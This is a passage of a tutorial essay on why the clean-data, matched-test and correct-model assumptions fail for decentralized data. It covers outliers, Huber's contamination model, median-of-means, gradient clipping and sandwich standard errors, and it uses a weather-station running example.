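# Why clean data, matched test data and a known model class fail as assumptions for decentralized data

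## The three assumptions and what decentralized data are

Machine learning fits a prediction rule to examples instead of having a programmer write the rule out. A spam filter learns from messages that people have sorted, and a language model learns from text that people have written. Most proofs about when such a rule will work on new cases rest on three assumptions: the examples contain few wild values, the new cases resemble the examples, and the process behind the examples belongs to a class of models that the method can choose from. A laboratory that takes its own measurements can often defend all three, but they are much harder to defend for data from thousands of people, devices and websites that nobody supervises as a whole. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) observe in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* that a single expert can rarely produce enough data for a modern model, so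 collecting it from outside sources has become standard procedure.

### Loss, averages and the textbook setting

Training data are a list of n points. In most problems each point is a pair, an input x and an output y, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. A prediction rule h turns x into a guess h(x), and a loss L(h(x), y) scores the guess. The loss might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a predicted number and the actual one. The quantity that matters is the expected loss,

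R(h) = E[L(h(x), y)],

which averages over everything that the underlying distribution p could produce. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows p. Anyone can compute the average loss on the n points at hand,

R̂(h) = (1/n) Σⱼ L(h(xⱼ), yⱼ),

and most training amounts to searching a model class H for the rule with the lowest R̂.

Inferring R from R̂ requires some link between the observed points and future ones. In the textbook setting, every point comes independently from the same distribution p, so the points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

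In a small example, 100 households in a city each own a weather station, and someone wants to know the city's temperature at noon. The true value is 20 °C. Each station reports 20 plus measurement noise, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C and independent of the noise at every other station. There is no input, so the "rule" is a single number θ, and under squared loss the θ with the lowest average loss is the average of the readings. Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that the average of n draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 is itself normal, with variance 1/n. For 100 stations the standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1 °C, so the average falls between 19.8 and 20.2 °C about 95% of the time. With 400 stations the standard error would be 0.05 °C.

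### What each assumption buys

The weather stations do so well because all three assumptions hold.

Few outliers and light tails come first. An outlier is a point, or a whole source of data, far from what the rest of the data suggest. A distribution has light tails if extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. In symbols, a quantity X with mean μ has light tails if some constant K satisfies

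E[exp(t(X − μ))] ≤ exp(K²t²/2) for every t.

The assumption also sets the corrupted fraction ε, the share of points about which one assumes nothing, to zero or close to it. Under this assumption, the plain average needs less data to be accurate with high confidence. Kamath shows that with light tails, its error stays below a constant times √(log(1/β)/n), where β is the accepted risk of missing the stated accuracy. If one knows only that the variance is finite, the best general bound is a constant times √(1/(βn)), and some distributions produce errors that large. Cutting β from one in ten to one in a million at the same accuracy takes about six times as much data with light tails, but can take a hundred thousand times as much with finite variance alone. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, a 2019 survey, concludes that anyone who wants the faster rate for every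 distribution with finite variance must give up the plain average. This problem does not arise at the weather stations, because the chance that a given reading is off by more than 4 °C is about 1 in 16,000.

Matched test data means that the distribution in use equals the distribution in training, p_test = p_train. This buys an honest estimate of performance. A developer sets aside m labelled points, keeps them out of training and counts the mistakes on them. For a loss between 0 and 1, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, that with probability at least 1 − δ

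R(h) ≤ held-out error + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With 10,000 held-out points and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. It is the same for a network with billions of parameters as for a straight line, because each held-out point works like the toss of a coin with an unknown chance of "mistake". Developers rely heavily on held-out tests because the margin doesn't depend on the model, but it is valid only if the held-out points come from the distribution the rule will be used on.

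This dependence goes back at least to 1693, when Edmond Halley built a life table from the births and deaths of Breslau and used it to work out a formula for pricing annuities, which the English crown was selling at the time (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). Such prices suit English buyers only if the English die at the same rates as the people of Breslau. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (2024) shows how far a held-out test can mislead when the match fails. It constructs a case where validation sites fill the map ever more densely and the held-out error falls to 0, while the error at the one place of interest is 1. For the weather stations, the match is perfect. If someone holds back another hundred stations of the same kind, the estimate's squared error on their readings averages 1.01, of which 1 is the noise in those readings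 and 0.01 is the error of the estimate.

The remaining assumption is a known model class. In distribution learning, this means that p belongs to the class 𝒫 that the method searches. In prediction, it means that H contains a rule with the lowest possible expected loss. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) measure departures from the assumption by the total variation distance from p to the nearest member of the class, which is zero when the assumption holds. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

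If the class contains the true distribution p, then under mild technical conditions the best fit converges to p as the data grow. Maximum likelihood, for example, scores each candidate distribution q by the average of −log q over the data. As the data grow, this average approaches its expected value under p, which is lower at q = p than at any other distribution. For the stations, the class is "normal with standard deviation 1 and unknown centre", and the truth is the member with its centre at 20.

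The assumptions about outliers and about the model class are related. The MIT notes point out that the mathematics used for data with an ε fraction of corrupted points also applies to clean data whose true distribution is a distance ε from the chosen model class. A guarantee for one problem can therefore also apply to the other, provided that distance is small.

### Decentralized data

Decentralized data are data produced by many sources that no single party controls or can fully check. A source is a single person, device, organization or website. Most decentralized data fall into four cases.

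- Paid annotators label images or rate texts through a crowdsourcing platform. The buyer sees the labels and very little of how the workers arrived at them. Konstantinov and Lampert name biased and noisy labels, from incompetent or malicious workers, as the typical problem.
- Phones supply the typing from which a keyboard learns to correct misspellings. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, open with this case and note that each person types far too little to learn from alone, so the method has to pool.
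- Home sensors, such as weather stations, report from wherever their owners happened to put them.
- Web pages supply text and pictures, and anyone can publish one. Qiao and Valiant recall "Google bombing", in which groups of people set links so that, in September 2006, a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's biography at the top.

The definition does not depend on where the data are stored. A copy of the web on one company's disks is still decentralized, because the company did not write the pages and cannot check them all. Checking is even harder when the raw data never leave their sources, as in federated learning, where many sources compute updates to one shared model.

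Qiao and Valiant's formulation fits all four cases. The goal is to learn a target distribution p from N sources. Source i has its own distribution pᵢ and supplies a batch of at least k points. For at least (1 − ε)N of the sources, pᵢ is within distance η of p, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. The other εN sources may send anything, and whoever runs them may even look at the honest batches first. The textbook setting is the special case ε = 0 and η = 0. The weather stations are an example, with N = 100, k = 1 and every pᵢ equal to the same normal distribution around 20 °C.

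Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2k), even with unlimited sources. Larger batches shrink the ε term, which is due to corruption, because two distributions that differ slightly on one point differ more visibly over k points. They don't shrink the η term, which is due to differences among honest sources, so the formulation keeps η and ε separate.

Konstantinov and Lampert reach a related conclusion for prediction, in an inequality where all three assumptions have a visible place. Give source i a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, and let mᵢ be its number of points. Let ĥ be the rule in H with the lowest weighted average loss, and let h* be the rule in H that is best for the target. If no loss ever exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

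R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 4 Σ wᵢCᵢ + 2 Σ wᵢ d(pᵢ, p) + 6M √(ln(4/δ)/2) √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

Here Cᵢ measures how easily the rules in H can fit pure noise on source i's data, and d(pᵢ, p) is the largest gap, over all rules in H, between expected loss on source i and expected loss on the target. M is an upper bound on the loss. Matched data would make every d(pᵢ, p) zero, and a correct model class would make R(h*) as low as any rule can achieve. With equal weights and m points per source, the last square root is 1/√(Nm), so adding sources keeps reducing that term, but it doesn't reduce the mismatch term unless the new sources are closer to the target.

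### Heterogeneity, faults and manipulation

A source can depart from p for reasons that call for different responses. Heterogeneity means genuine differences between the distributions of different sources. In Qiao and Valiant's example, some people have wider fingers than others and so make different typing errors. A fault is an unintended error, such as one caused by a failing sensor or a worker who misread the instructions. Manipulation means that someone deliberately chooses the data to move the result, perhaps to make a competitor's autocorrect look bad.

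We often cannot tell from the data alone which of these has happened. An annotator who marks a mild joke as offensive may find it offensive, may have clicked the wrong button, or may want the resulting filter to block jokes of that kind. The label is the same in each case, but deleting an honest opinion removes information about the population and makes the estimate worse, while deleting a mistaken click makes it better. A manipulator can adapt to whatever rule is used to delete labels.

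| Departure | Few outliers, light tails | Test data match training data | Model class contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneity | Violated if an honest source lies far from the rest | Violated if the mix of sources in use differs from the mix in training | Violated if the model treats all sources as alike |
| Faults | Violated if the errors are large or common | Violated if the faults affect training data only | Violated if the model has no term for the fault |
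| Manipulation | Violated, though hostile values may look ordinary | Violated if the rule will serve honest users | Violated if hostile sources react to the honest data |

In the formal setting, ε covers both faults and manipulation, since it stands for sources about which one assumes nothing. A guarantee that holds under the worst possible behaviour also holds under ordinary faults, such as a flat battery. But ε also includes any honest source whose pᵢ is further than η from p, so an unusual person counts as corrupted. The choice of p can also be disputed. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) notes that the ideal model for one user often differs from the ideal model for another, in which case a single target is a compromise.

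### Who questioned the assumptions together

Researchers had doubted each assumption separately for decades. By 2016 several researchers, many at Stanford, were studying the three together. Percy Liang, a computer scientist there, held a grant for a project on predictable AI, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, reproduces his summary. It lists three barriers to safe deployment: methods concentrate on fitting observed outputs, they handle a single specified set of test conditions, and most systems cannot detect that their assumptions have failed. These barriers do not quite match the three assumptions, but the overlap is clearest in the technical abstract, which describes a "tacit assumption" that training and test conditions are similar and gives changing user preferences and blacked-out sensors as ways it breaks. Kumar's page also describes a workshop of June 2016, Reliable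 Machine Learning in the Wild, whose topics covered all three assumptions: they included attacks on training data, changes of domain and misspecified model classes.

Liang returned to the subject in a talk, with slides published as Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016), *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*. The slides are dated 5 January 2016, evidently a slip for 2017, since the programme in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists Liang as speaking on 5 January of that year. They start with the classic assumption that training and test data have the same distribution. They then note that the usual relaxation, in which the two distributions are only approximately equal, does not cover disasters or determined adversaries. One alternative they propose is a system that answers only if all models consistent with the training data agree, and otherwise outputs "don't know". Its guarantee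 assumes that some mapping in the model class makes no errors at all. The proposal therefore weakens the assumption about test data but relies more on the assumption about the model class. Liang closed by asking whether the assumptions could be weakened.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) question the assumption that training data are clean. They write that the vast majority of theoretical results assume the available data are a reasonably reliable reflection of what one wants to learn. They name large crowdsourced datasets and unreliable sensors or devices as cases where this fails. In their setting, the honest fraction of the data, 1 − ε, may be well under half. They ask what a learner can still recover, for instance with a small trusted sample.

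## From 1960: outliers and heavy tails make averages unreliable

The classic warning about nearly clean data is a 1960 paper by the statistician John Tukey. His best-known example concerns how to estimate the spread of a set of measurements. The usual estimate is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The mean deviation is the average distance itself, without squaring. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, recalls that Ronald Fisher and the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued over the two around 1920. Fisher pointed out that for exactly normal data the mean deviation is only 88% efficient, so it needs 100 observations to match the precision of the standard deviation with 88.

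Tukey mixed a normal distribution with a small share ε of a second one that has the same centre and three times the standard deviation:

(1 − ε) N(0, 1) + ε N(0, 9).

Tukey asked how large ε must be before the mean deviation becomes the better estimate. Later accounts disagree about the figure he printed. Stigler (2010) and Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, give it as 0.8%, while Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, gives 1.8%. Both figures are too high. Gerstenberger and Vogel calculate 0.175%, and Hampel and Kafadar both credit Peter Huber with a corrected value of 0.18%, or about two wide observations in a thousand. According to Stigler, Tukey had asked several colleagues the question, and only Fisher foresaw that so little contamination could have such a large effect.

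The standard deviation loses its advantage because it squares distances from the mean, so its precision depends on their fourth powers. The average fourth power in the wide distribution is 81 times that in the narrow one. At ε = 0.175%, the variance of the mixture is only 1.4% higher than that of clean data, but its average fourth power is 14% higher. In large samples, this raises the sampling variance of the standard deviation by 18% and that of the mean deviation by less than 3%, which is enough to cancel the advantage Fisher found for the standard deviation. At ε = 0.8%, the mean deviation is 35% more efficient, according to Gerstenberger and Vogel's values.

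Nobody could find this problem by looking at the data, because a sample with so few wide observations is almost impossible to tell from a normal one. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, treats this as Tukey's main insight. People notice gross departures from normality, so the damage comes from departures they can barely detect or cannot detect at all.

The average does better under Tukey's mixture, though not well. Hampel puts its efficiency at about 70% when ε is 10%. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, stays above about 95% for any ε from 0 to 10% if it drops 6% at each end. Hampel also collected reports of gross errors in real data, including rates of 8–12% in a spot check of clinical data and at least 5% in seismogram readings. He concluded that 5–10% was the rule rather than the exception. Those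 figures are more than fifty years old and come from data that professionals gathered, so they can't be applied to phones or web pages, but they make it hard to defend the assumption that ε is exactly zero.

### Huber's contamination model

Tukey's bad observations were still quite well behaved, since they scattered evenly around the right value. In 1964 Huber dropped that restriction. In his model the data come from

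(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of interest and Q can be anything. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) notes that the average then has no bound on its error, because its expected value is (1 − ε) times the mean of P plus ε times the mean of Q.

Suppose one of the 100 weather stations gets stuck at 120 °C when the true temperature is 20 °C. Its error of 100 °C is divided by 100 in the average, so the result moves by 1 °C, or ten standard errors. If ten stations report arbitrarily high values, the average can rise without limit.

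The median, the middle value of the sorted readings, behaves very differently. Ten high readings push the middle of the list up a few places among the 90 good ones, and it makes no difference whether they are at 30 °C or 3,000 °C. With Φ(m) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m, the shift m solves

0.9 · Φ(m) = 0.5,

which gives m ≈ 0.14 °C.

No sensible method has a better worst case than the median here. Let φ be the standard normal density, and suppose the readings have the density 0.9 · max{φ(x − 19.86), φ(x − 20.14)}. This is a valid density because it integrates to 0.9 · 2 · Φ(0.14) = 1. It is at least 0.9 times the normal density centred at 19.86, and also at least 0.9 times the one centred at 20.14. Ten per cent contamination can therefore produce exactly this distribution of readings at either true temperature, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.14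 °C in one of the two cases, however many stations there are. The short course proves more generally that the median has the smallest worst-case bias among all methods that shift their answer by a when every reading shifts by a.

In Huber's model the contamination arrives at random, which suits faults better than manipulation. A stronger model lets an adversary look at all n points and then replace εn of them. For normal data in one dimension the median survives this too. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) shows that with about 1/ε² points its error is of order ε even if the added points are the worst possible, and that no method can improve on that order. (In many dimensions the obvious generalization, a median for each coordinate, loses accuracy as the number of coordinates grows.)

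### Breakdown points and Huber's loss

The breakdown point of an estimate is the largest share of the data that someone could replace with arbitrary values while the change in the estimate stays bounded. It is 0 for the average, because replacing a single point can shift the average by any amount. It is ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋/n for the median of n points, or 49% for 100 stations. Hardly any estimate can do better, because if half the readings are near 20 °C and half are near 120 °C, nothing in the data shows which half was replaced.

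However, a high breakdown point guarantees very little about accuracy. With 40 bad stations out of 100, the median's error is still bounded, but it can reach almost 1 °C, and with 49 it can reach about 2 °C. Huber later complained that uncritical insistence on breakdown points close to 50% was as foolish as uncritical use of procedures with breakdown points below 5%.

The median also has a price when the data are clean. Its standard error for the 100 stations is about 0.125 °C, so it wastes over a third of the readings compared with the average. Huber looked for something in between, by changing the loss. The average minimizes the sum of squared distances and the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances. Huber's loss is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones:

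ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k.

The slope of the Huber loss equals t, a reading's distance from the estimate, up to the threshold k and stays at k beyond it. A reading within the threshold therefore pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance, as it would with the average, but no reading can pull harder than k.

Huber's loss is the best worst-case choice in a specific sense. Suppose P is normal and Q can be any symmetric distribution. For each loss, find the Q that makes the large-sample variance of the estimate as high as possible. Huber's loss has the lowest such maximum, provided that k solves

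2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

For ε = 10%, this gives k ≈ 1.14. The estimate's worst-case variance is then about 1.49 times the variance of the average on clean data, while the average's worst-case variance is unbounded. On clean data, the estimate's variance is only about 8% higher than the average's.

For the weather stations, with all errors in °C, the three estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | Standard error, clean data | Shift from one station at 120 °C | Largest shift from ten bad stations | Breakdown point |
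|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.100 | 1.00 | unlimited | 0 |
| Median | 0.125 | 0.013 | 0.14 | 49% |
| Huber's loss, k = 1.14 | 0.104 | 0.015 | 0.17 | 49% |

The restriction to symmetric Q is a weakness for decentralized data, because faults and manipulation often push values in one direction. The median does slightly better against this one-sided contamination, but the difference between 0.14 and 0.17 °C is small compared with the difference between either of them and the average. Huber reports that Tukey similarly thought it mattered little which robust method people used, as long as they used one. Tukey also advised running the classical and robust methods side by side, and thinking hard whenever their results differ enough to matter.

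### Why deleting suspicious points is not enough

The obvious alternative is to delete the bad readings and average the rest. Hampel observes that good practitioners had always done something like this informally, and he thinks any halfway reasonable rule for rejecting outliers prevents the worst. Such a rule would certainly catch the single station at 120 °C, which lies almost ten standard deviations from the average of all 100 readings.

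Suppose ten stations now report 120 °C, and we delete every reading more than three standard deviations from the average. The ten bad readings pull the average up to 30 °C and inflate the standard deviation to about 30 °C. Each bad reading is then 90 °C from the average, just under three standard deviations, so the rule deletes nothing. Moving the bad readings to 1,000 °C doesn't change this, because the standard deviation grows with their distance from the average. In what statisticians call masking, several outliers hide one another by distorting the statistics used to detect them.

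The ten stations can be identified in this case by their distance from the median, which is about 130 times the median station's distance. But the median is already a robust estimate, so this method requires one before anything is deleted. The short course likewise notes that outliers may be hard to recognize without a robust estimate.

Contamination close to the good data is even harder to remove. If ten bad stations report 22 °C, each reading looks plausible by itself, since a good station reads at least that high about one time in forty. Together they raise the average by 0.2 °C. A rule that judges readings one at a time cannot remove them without also removing good readings of 22 °C.

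In 1973, Hampel saw a growing danger because computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at. He preferred to set outliers aside and treat them separately instead of throwing them away. That is sound advice for a laboratory with a few strange measurements, but it is much less practical for a web crawl.

### When the extremes are real

The extreme values so far have been errors, but those in a heavy-tailed distribution are real data and are needed to estimate its mean. Suppose 99 households earn 40,000 a year and one earns 4,040,000. The average income is 80,000 and the median is 40,000. The median describes a typical household well, but a government that estimated total income by multiplying the median by the number of households would miss half of it.

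Hampel gave incomes as his example of data to which robust methods do not apply. If the goal is to estimate the expected value itself, and a few huge values largely determine it, he saw little to do except find a suitable model, watch the tail carefully "and otherwise hope and pray".

Contamination and heavy tails can also produce identical data. If 99% of values are 0, 1% are 10, and all of them are honest, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. If the 1% are corrupted, the correct mean is 0. Deleting the 10s therefore gives an error of 0.1 in the first case, and keeping them gives the same error in the second. The same construction works for any small fraction ε of outlying values, placed about σ/√ε from the rest, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest data when the outlying values are honest. An error of order σ√ε is therefore unavoidable when nothing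 is known about the honest data except that their variance is finite.

An error of order √ε is much worse than the order-ε error for normal data. For ε = 1%, √ε is ten times as large as ε. The University of Washington notes prove that a trimmed mean achieves the order-√ε error. It removes the highest 2ε and the lowest 2ε of the points and averages the rest. With probability 9/10, its error is at most a constant times σ√ε + σ/√n. Trimming also discards extreme honest points, but the finite variance limits how much they can contribute to the mean.

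### Median-of-means

Even without contamination, heavy tails make the plain average unreliable in rare cases. The finite-variance guarantee from the previous section, which follows from Chebyshev's inequality, is σ/√(nδ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001 this is 0.32σ, and the following example shows why the guarantee can't be much smaller. Suppose each value is 0 except with probability one in ten million, when it is +3,162 or −3,162 with equal chance. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In about 999 of every 1,000 samples of 10,000 points, no large value appears and the average is exactly right. In the remaining sample, a large value appears once and moves the average by 0.32.

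Median-of-means avoids this by limiting the damage to one part of the data. It works as follows.

1. Choose δ, and set the number of blocks k to 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up.
2. Divide the n points at random into k blocks of equal size m = n/k.
3. Compute the plain average of each block.
4. Report the median of the k block averages.

The short course proves that the median's error is at most σ√(4k/n), which is of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ/√m of the mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than that only if at least half of the block averages are. On average, at most a quarter of them are, and since the blocks are independent, the chance that at least half are is at most exp(−k/8). The choice of k makes this at most δ.

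For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, k is 56. Each block has 178 points, with a few left over, and the guaranteed error bound is 0.15σ, less than half the bound for the average. In the example above, the single large value ruins one block average but has little effect on the median of the 56. The advantage depends heavily on δ.

| Allowed chance of failure δ | Guarantee for the average, n = 10,000 | Number of blocks | Guarantee for median-of-means |
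|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03σ | 19 | 0.09σ |
| 0.001 | 0.32σ | 56 | 0.15σ |
| 0.000001 | 10σ | 111 | 0.21σ |

The average has the better guarantee when the failure probability δ is above roughly 0.6%, so by these bounds an analyst who needs one estimate and accepts a 5% risk gains nothing from median-of-means. Median-of-means helps when a failure would have serious consequences, or when a system makes so many estimates that a one-in-a-thousand failure happens every day. For light-tailed data, the average remains the better choice at any δ. If the 10,000 points were normal, their average would be within 0.033σ of the true mean with probability 99.9%.

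Median-of-means handles heavy tails, but it tolerates much less contamination than the median of the raw points. With 10,000 points in 56 blocks, 28 bad points, less than 0.3% of the data, can move the estimate without limit if each falls in a different block. More blocks increase the tolerance but make each block smaller and its average noisier. Tolerating a corrupted fraction ε of n points requires k > 2εn blocks, so each block has fewer than 1/(2ε) points and the guarantee is again no better than order σ√ε.

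Dividing decentralized data into blocks at random can fail. If one faulty source supplies 1,000 of the 10,000 points, a random division contaminates almost every block average. Keeping all of a source's points in one block limits the damage to that block. The independent units are then the sources, so the accuracy depends on the number of sources and how much they differ, and much less on the total number of points.

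### Gradient noise and clipping

Neural network training also relies on averages. The gradient of the loss on one example is a vector showing how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. A training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Gradient noise is the difference between this average and the gradient of the expected loss. If a few examples have far longer gradients than the rest, the noise has a heavy tail, and a single example can determine a whole step.

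The usual protection is clipping, which shortens any gradient g whose length ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold τ:

clip(g) = g · min(1, τ/‖g‖).

For the weather stations, clipping gradients is equivalent to using Huber's loss. With the loss t²/2, the gradient for a reading x is the current estimate minus x, and clipping it at k gives exactly the gradient of Huber's loss. The idea goes back further, to Charles Winsor, a colleague who taught Tukey to distrust extreme values. Kafadar quotes Tukey's summary of Winsor's principle, that the size of a wild observation is untrustworthy but its direction still deserves attention. Clipping follows this principle closely because it shortens a large gradient without changing its direction.

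Clipping each gradient before averaging limits an outlier's influence much more than clipping the average. In a batch with 99 gradients of length 1 and one of length 1,000, the long one contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, while the other 99 together contribute at most 0.99. Clipping each gradient at τ = 2 before averaging cuts the long one's contribution to 0.02. Training runs for large models commonly average first and clip the result. The step then has length at most 2, which prevents a sudden jump, but it still points almost entirely in the direction of the long gradient.

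Clipping before averaging also shortens honest gradients, which biases their mean. If the average squared length of the honest gradients is at most G², clipping shifts their mean by at most G²/(4τ). A larger batch does not reduce this bias. Raising τ does, but it also gives each extreme gradient more influence. On clean data, if τ grows in proportion to √n, both the bias and the influence of any one example shrink like 1/√n.

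With many sources, each sending one gradient, a corrupted fraction ε can move the clipped average by at most 2ετ. The two errors together are at most

2ετ + G²/(4τ),

before counting ordinary sampling noise. The bound is lowest at τ = G/√(8ε), where it equals G√(2ε). For ε = 1% this means clipping at about 3.5G and accepting an error of up to 0.14G. Clipping thus reaches the same √ε order as the trimmed mean, for the same reason: when all one knows is that the squared lengths have a finite average, honest extremes and corrupted ones can look alike. The bias falls mainly on the honest sources with the longest gradients, often those whose data the model fits worst, so the model learns more slowly from them.

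## From 1967: fitting a model class that does not contain the truth

Medians, trimmed means and clipping protect an estimate from a bad minority of the data. They do little when the data are clean but the model class is misspecified, meaning that no member of the class equals the distribution p that produced the data. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory of misspecification to work by David Cox and others in the early 1960s. Huber worked out in 1967 how maximum likelihood behaves under misspecification, and in the early 1980s the econometrician Halbert White turned the results into practical standard errors and tests.

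### What maximum likelihood finds

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from the true distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = E[log(p(X)/q(X))],

where X follows p. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and centres μ₀ and μ₁, it equals (μ₁ − μ₀)²/(2σ²).

As the data grow, the average of log q_θ that maximum likelihood maximizes over the parameter θ approaches

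E[log q_θ(X)] = E[log p(X)] − KL(p‖q_θ).

Only the last term depends on θ, so the θ with the highest likelihood also gives the smallest divergence. If one member of the class is closer to p than all others, the estimate converges to that member's parameter, θ*, under regularity conditions. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) refers readers to White's paper for those conditions.

The closest member in a model class may still be the wrong thing to report. The 100 household incomes in the previous section have an average of 80,000 and a median of 40,000. Fitting a normal distribution to them estimates its centre by the average. Fitting a double-exponential distribution, whose density falls off with the absolute distance from its centre, gives the median. Both classes are wrong for these data, and the answer depends on which one is chosen. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984),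 in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a wrong likelihood to estimate means consistently. The normal likelihood meets this condition, but the double-exponential likelihood does not.

Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, note that KL divergence is particularly sensitive to outliers, so the closest member of the model class may not be meaningful. The divergence becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to values that do occur. With ten weather stations stuck at 120 °C, as in the previous section, the closest normal distribution is therefore centred at 30 °C, where there are no readings.

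### The sandwich formula

The usual standard errors also fail, because their derivation assumes that the class contains p. Let z(x, θ) be the derivative of log q_θ(x) with respect to θ, which measures how strongly a point x pulls on the estimate. At the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ the pulls sum to zero. Expanding that condition around θ* gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ A⁻¹ · (1/n) Σⱼ z(xⱼ, θ*), where A = −E[∂z/∂θ].

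The average pull has variance B/n, where B is the variance of z(X, θ*), so

Var(θ̂) ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

This is called the sandwich formula because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. If the class contains p, A equals B and the formula reduces to the usual A⁻¹/n. If not, it can give a larger or smaller variance than the usual formula. Averaging over the observed points gives estimates of A and B.

Suppose an analyst fits an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, to the gaps between device failures. The Stanford notes derive a sandwich standard error of s/(x̄²√n) for the estimated failure rate, where x̄ is the average gap and s is the standard deviation of the n gaps. The usual standard error is 1/(x̄√n). With 400 gaps averaging 10 days and a standard deviation of 20 days, the estimated rate is 0.1 failures per day. Its standard error is 0.010 by the sandwich formula and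 0.005 by the usual one.

Buja and colleagues compare the formulas in a regression of homeless counts in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on income and building use. For the share of industrial buildings, the sandwich standard error is 1.84 times the usual one. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error therefore drops from 2.8 to 1.5, and the estimate is no longer significant by the usual standard. For median income, the sandwich standard error is 42% smaller than the usual one. Such gaps are evidence that the model is wrong, and White builds tests on this idea, as do Buja and colleagues.

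The sandwich formula corrects only the estimated uncertainty around θ*. In *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009), David Freedman objects that a nearly correct model hardly needs the correction, while a badly wrong one leaves the user with an accurate standard error for a parameter that probably means nothing. The statistician Nancy Reid (2024) describes the approach as changing the goal of inference and then proceeding more or less as usual. That can be reasonable, since a straight-line summary of a slightly curved relation is often useful.

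But the summary depends on where the inputs lie. If y = x² and x is uniform between 0 and 1, the best straight line has slope 1, while for x uniform between 1 and 2 it has slope 3. The relation is the same in both cases and only the inputs differ, which is why a wrong model class is especially vulnerable to covariate shift. Buja and colleagues add that the sandwich standard error is not robust to heavy tails.

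### Pooling sources that disagree

Decentralized data can make a model class wrong even if the class would suit every single source. Suppose diners rate dishes, x is how much spicier a dish is than average, and y is how much the diner likes it. Half the diners follow y = x and half follow y = −x. If x has mean 0 and the same distribution in both groups, the pooled slope is

E[xy]/E[x²] = ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1) = 0.

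The pooled model predicts that no diner cares about spice, which is wrong for every diner. If 70% of the diners were in the first group, the slope would be 0.4, which would not fit any of them either.

With more data, the fit only estimates the useless slope of 0 more precisely. With 10,000 diners, one rating each and normally distributed x with standard deviation 1, the usual standard error of the slope is 0.010 and the sandwich standard error is 0.017. The sandwich value is correct, because slopes from repeated surveys would scatter around 0 by about that much. A plot would reveal the problem here, since the points form a cross, but the problem would be much harder to see with noisy ratings and dozens of inputs. The same difficulty arises when reward models are trained on data from people who disagree.

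### Many readings from few sources

Data can also violate the model class when points from the same source are not independent. Suppose each of the 100 weather stations now gives 100 readings. A station on a sunny wall always reads too high and one in the shade always reads too low, so each station has a fixed offset. These offsets have a standard deviation of 1 °C across stations, and each reading also has its own noise with the same standard deviation.

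A single reading has variance 1 + 1 = 2. If all 10,000 readings were independent, the standard error of their average would be √(2/10,000) = 0.014 °C. But there are only 100 offsets to average over, so the true variance is

1/100 + 1/10,000 = 0.0101,

and the true standard error is 0.10 °C, about seven times larger. An interval meant to contain the true temperature 95% of the time contains it about 22% of the time. The 10,000 readings are worth about 198 independent ones.

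| Stations | Readings per station | Standard error if all readings were independent (°C) | True standard error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The basic sandwich formula doesn't help here, because it too treats readings as independent and returns 0.014. Imbens and Kolesar credit the extension to clustered data to Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger in 1986. Their version adds up the residuals within each source before squaring:

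Var(average) ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢ (Σⱼ rᵢⱼ)²,

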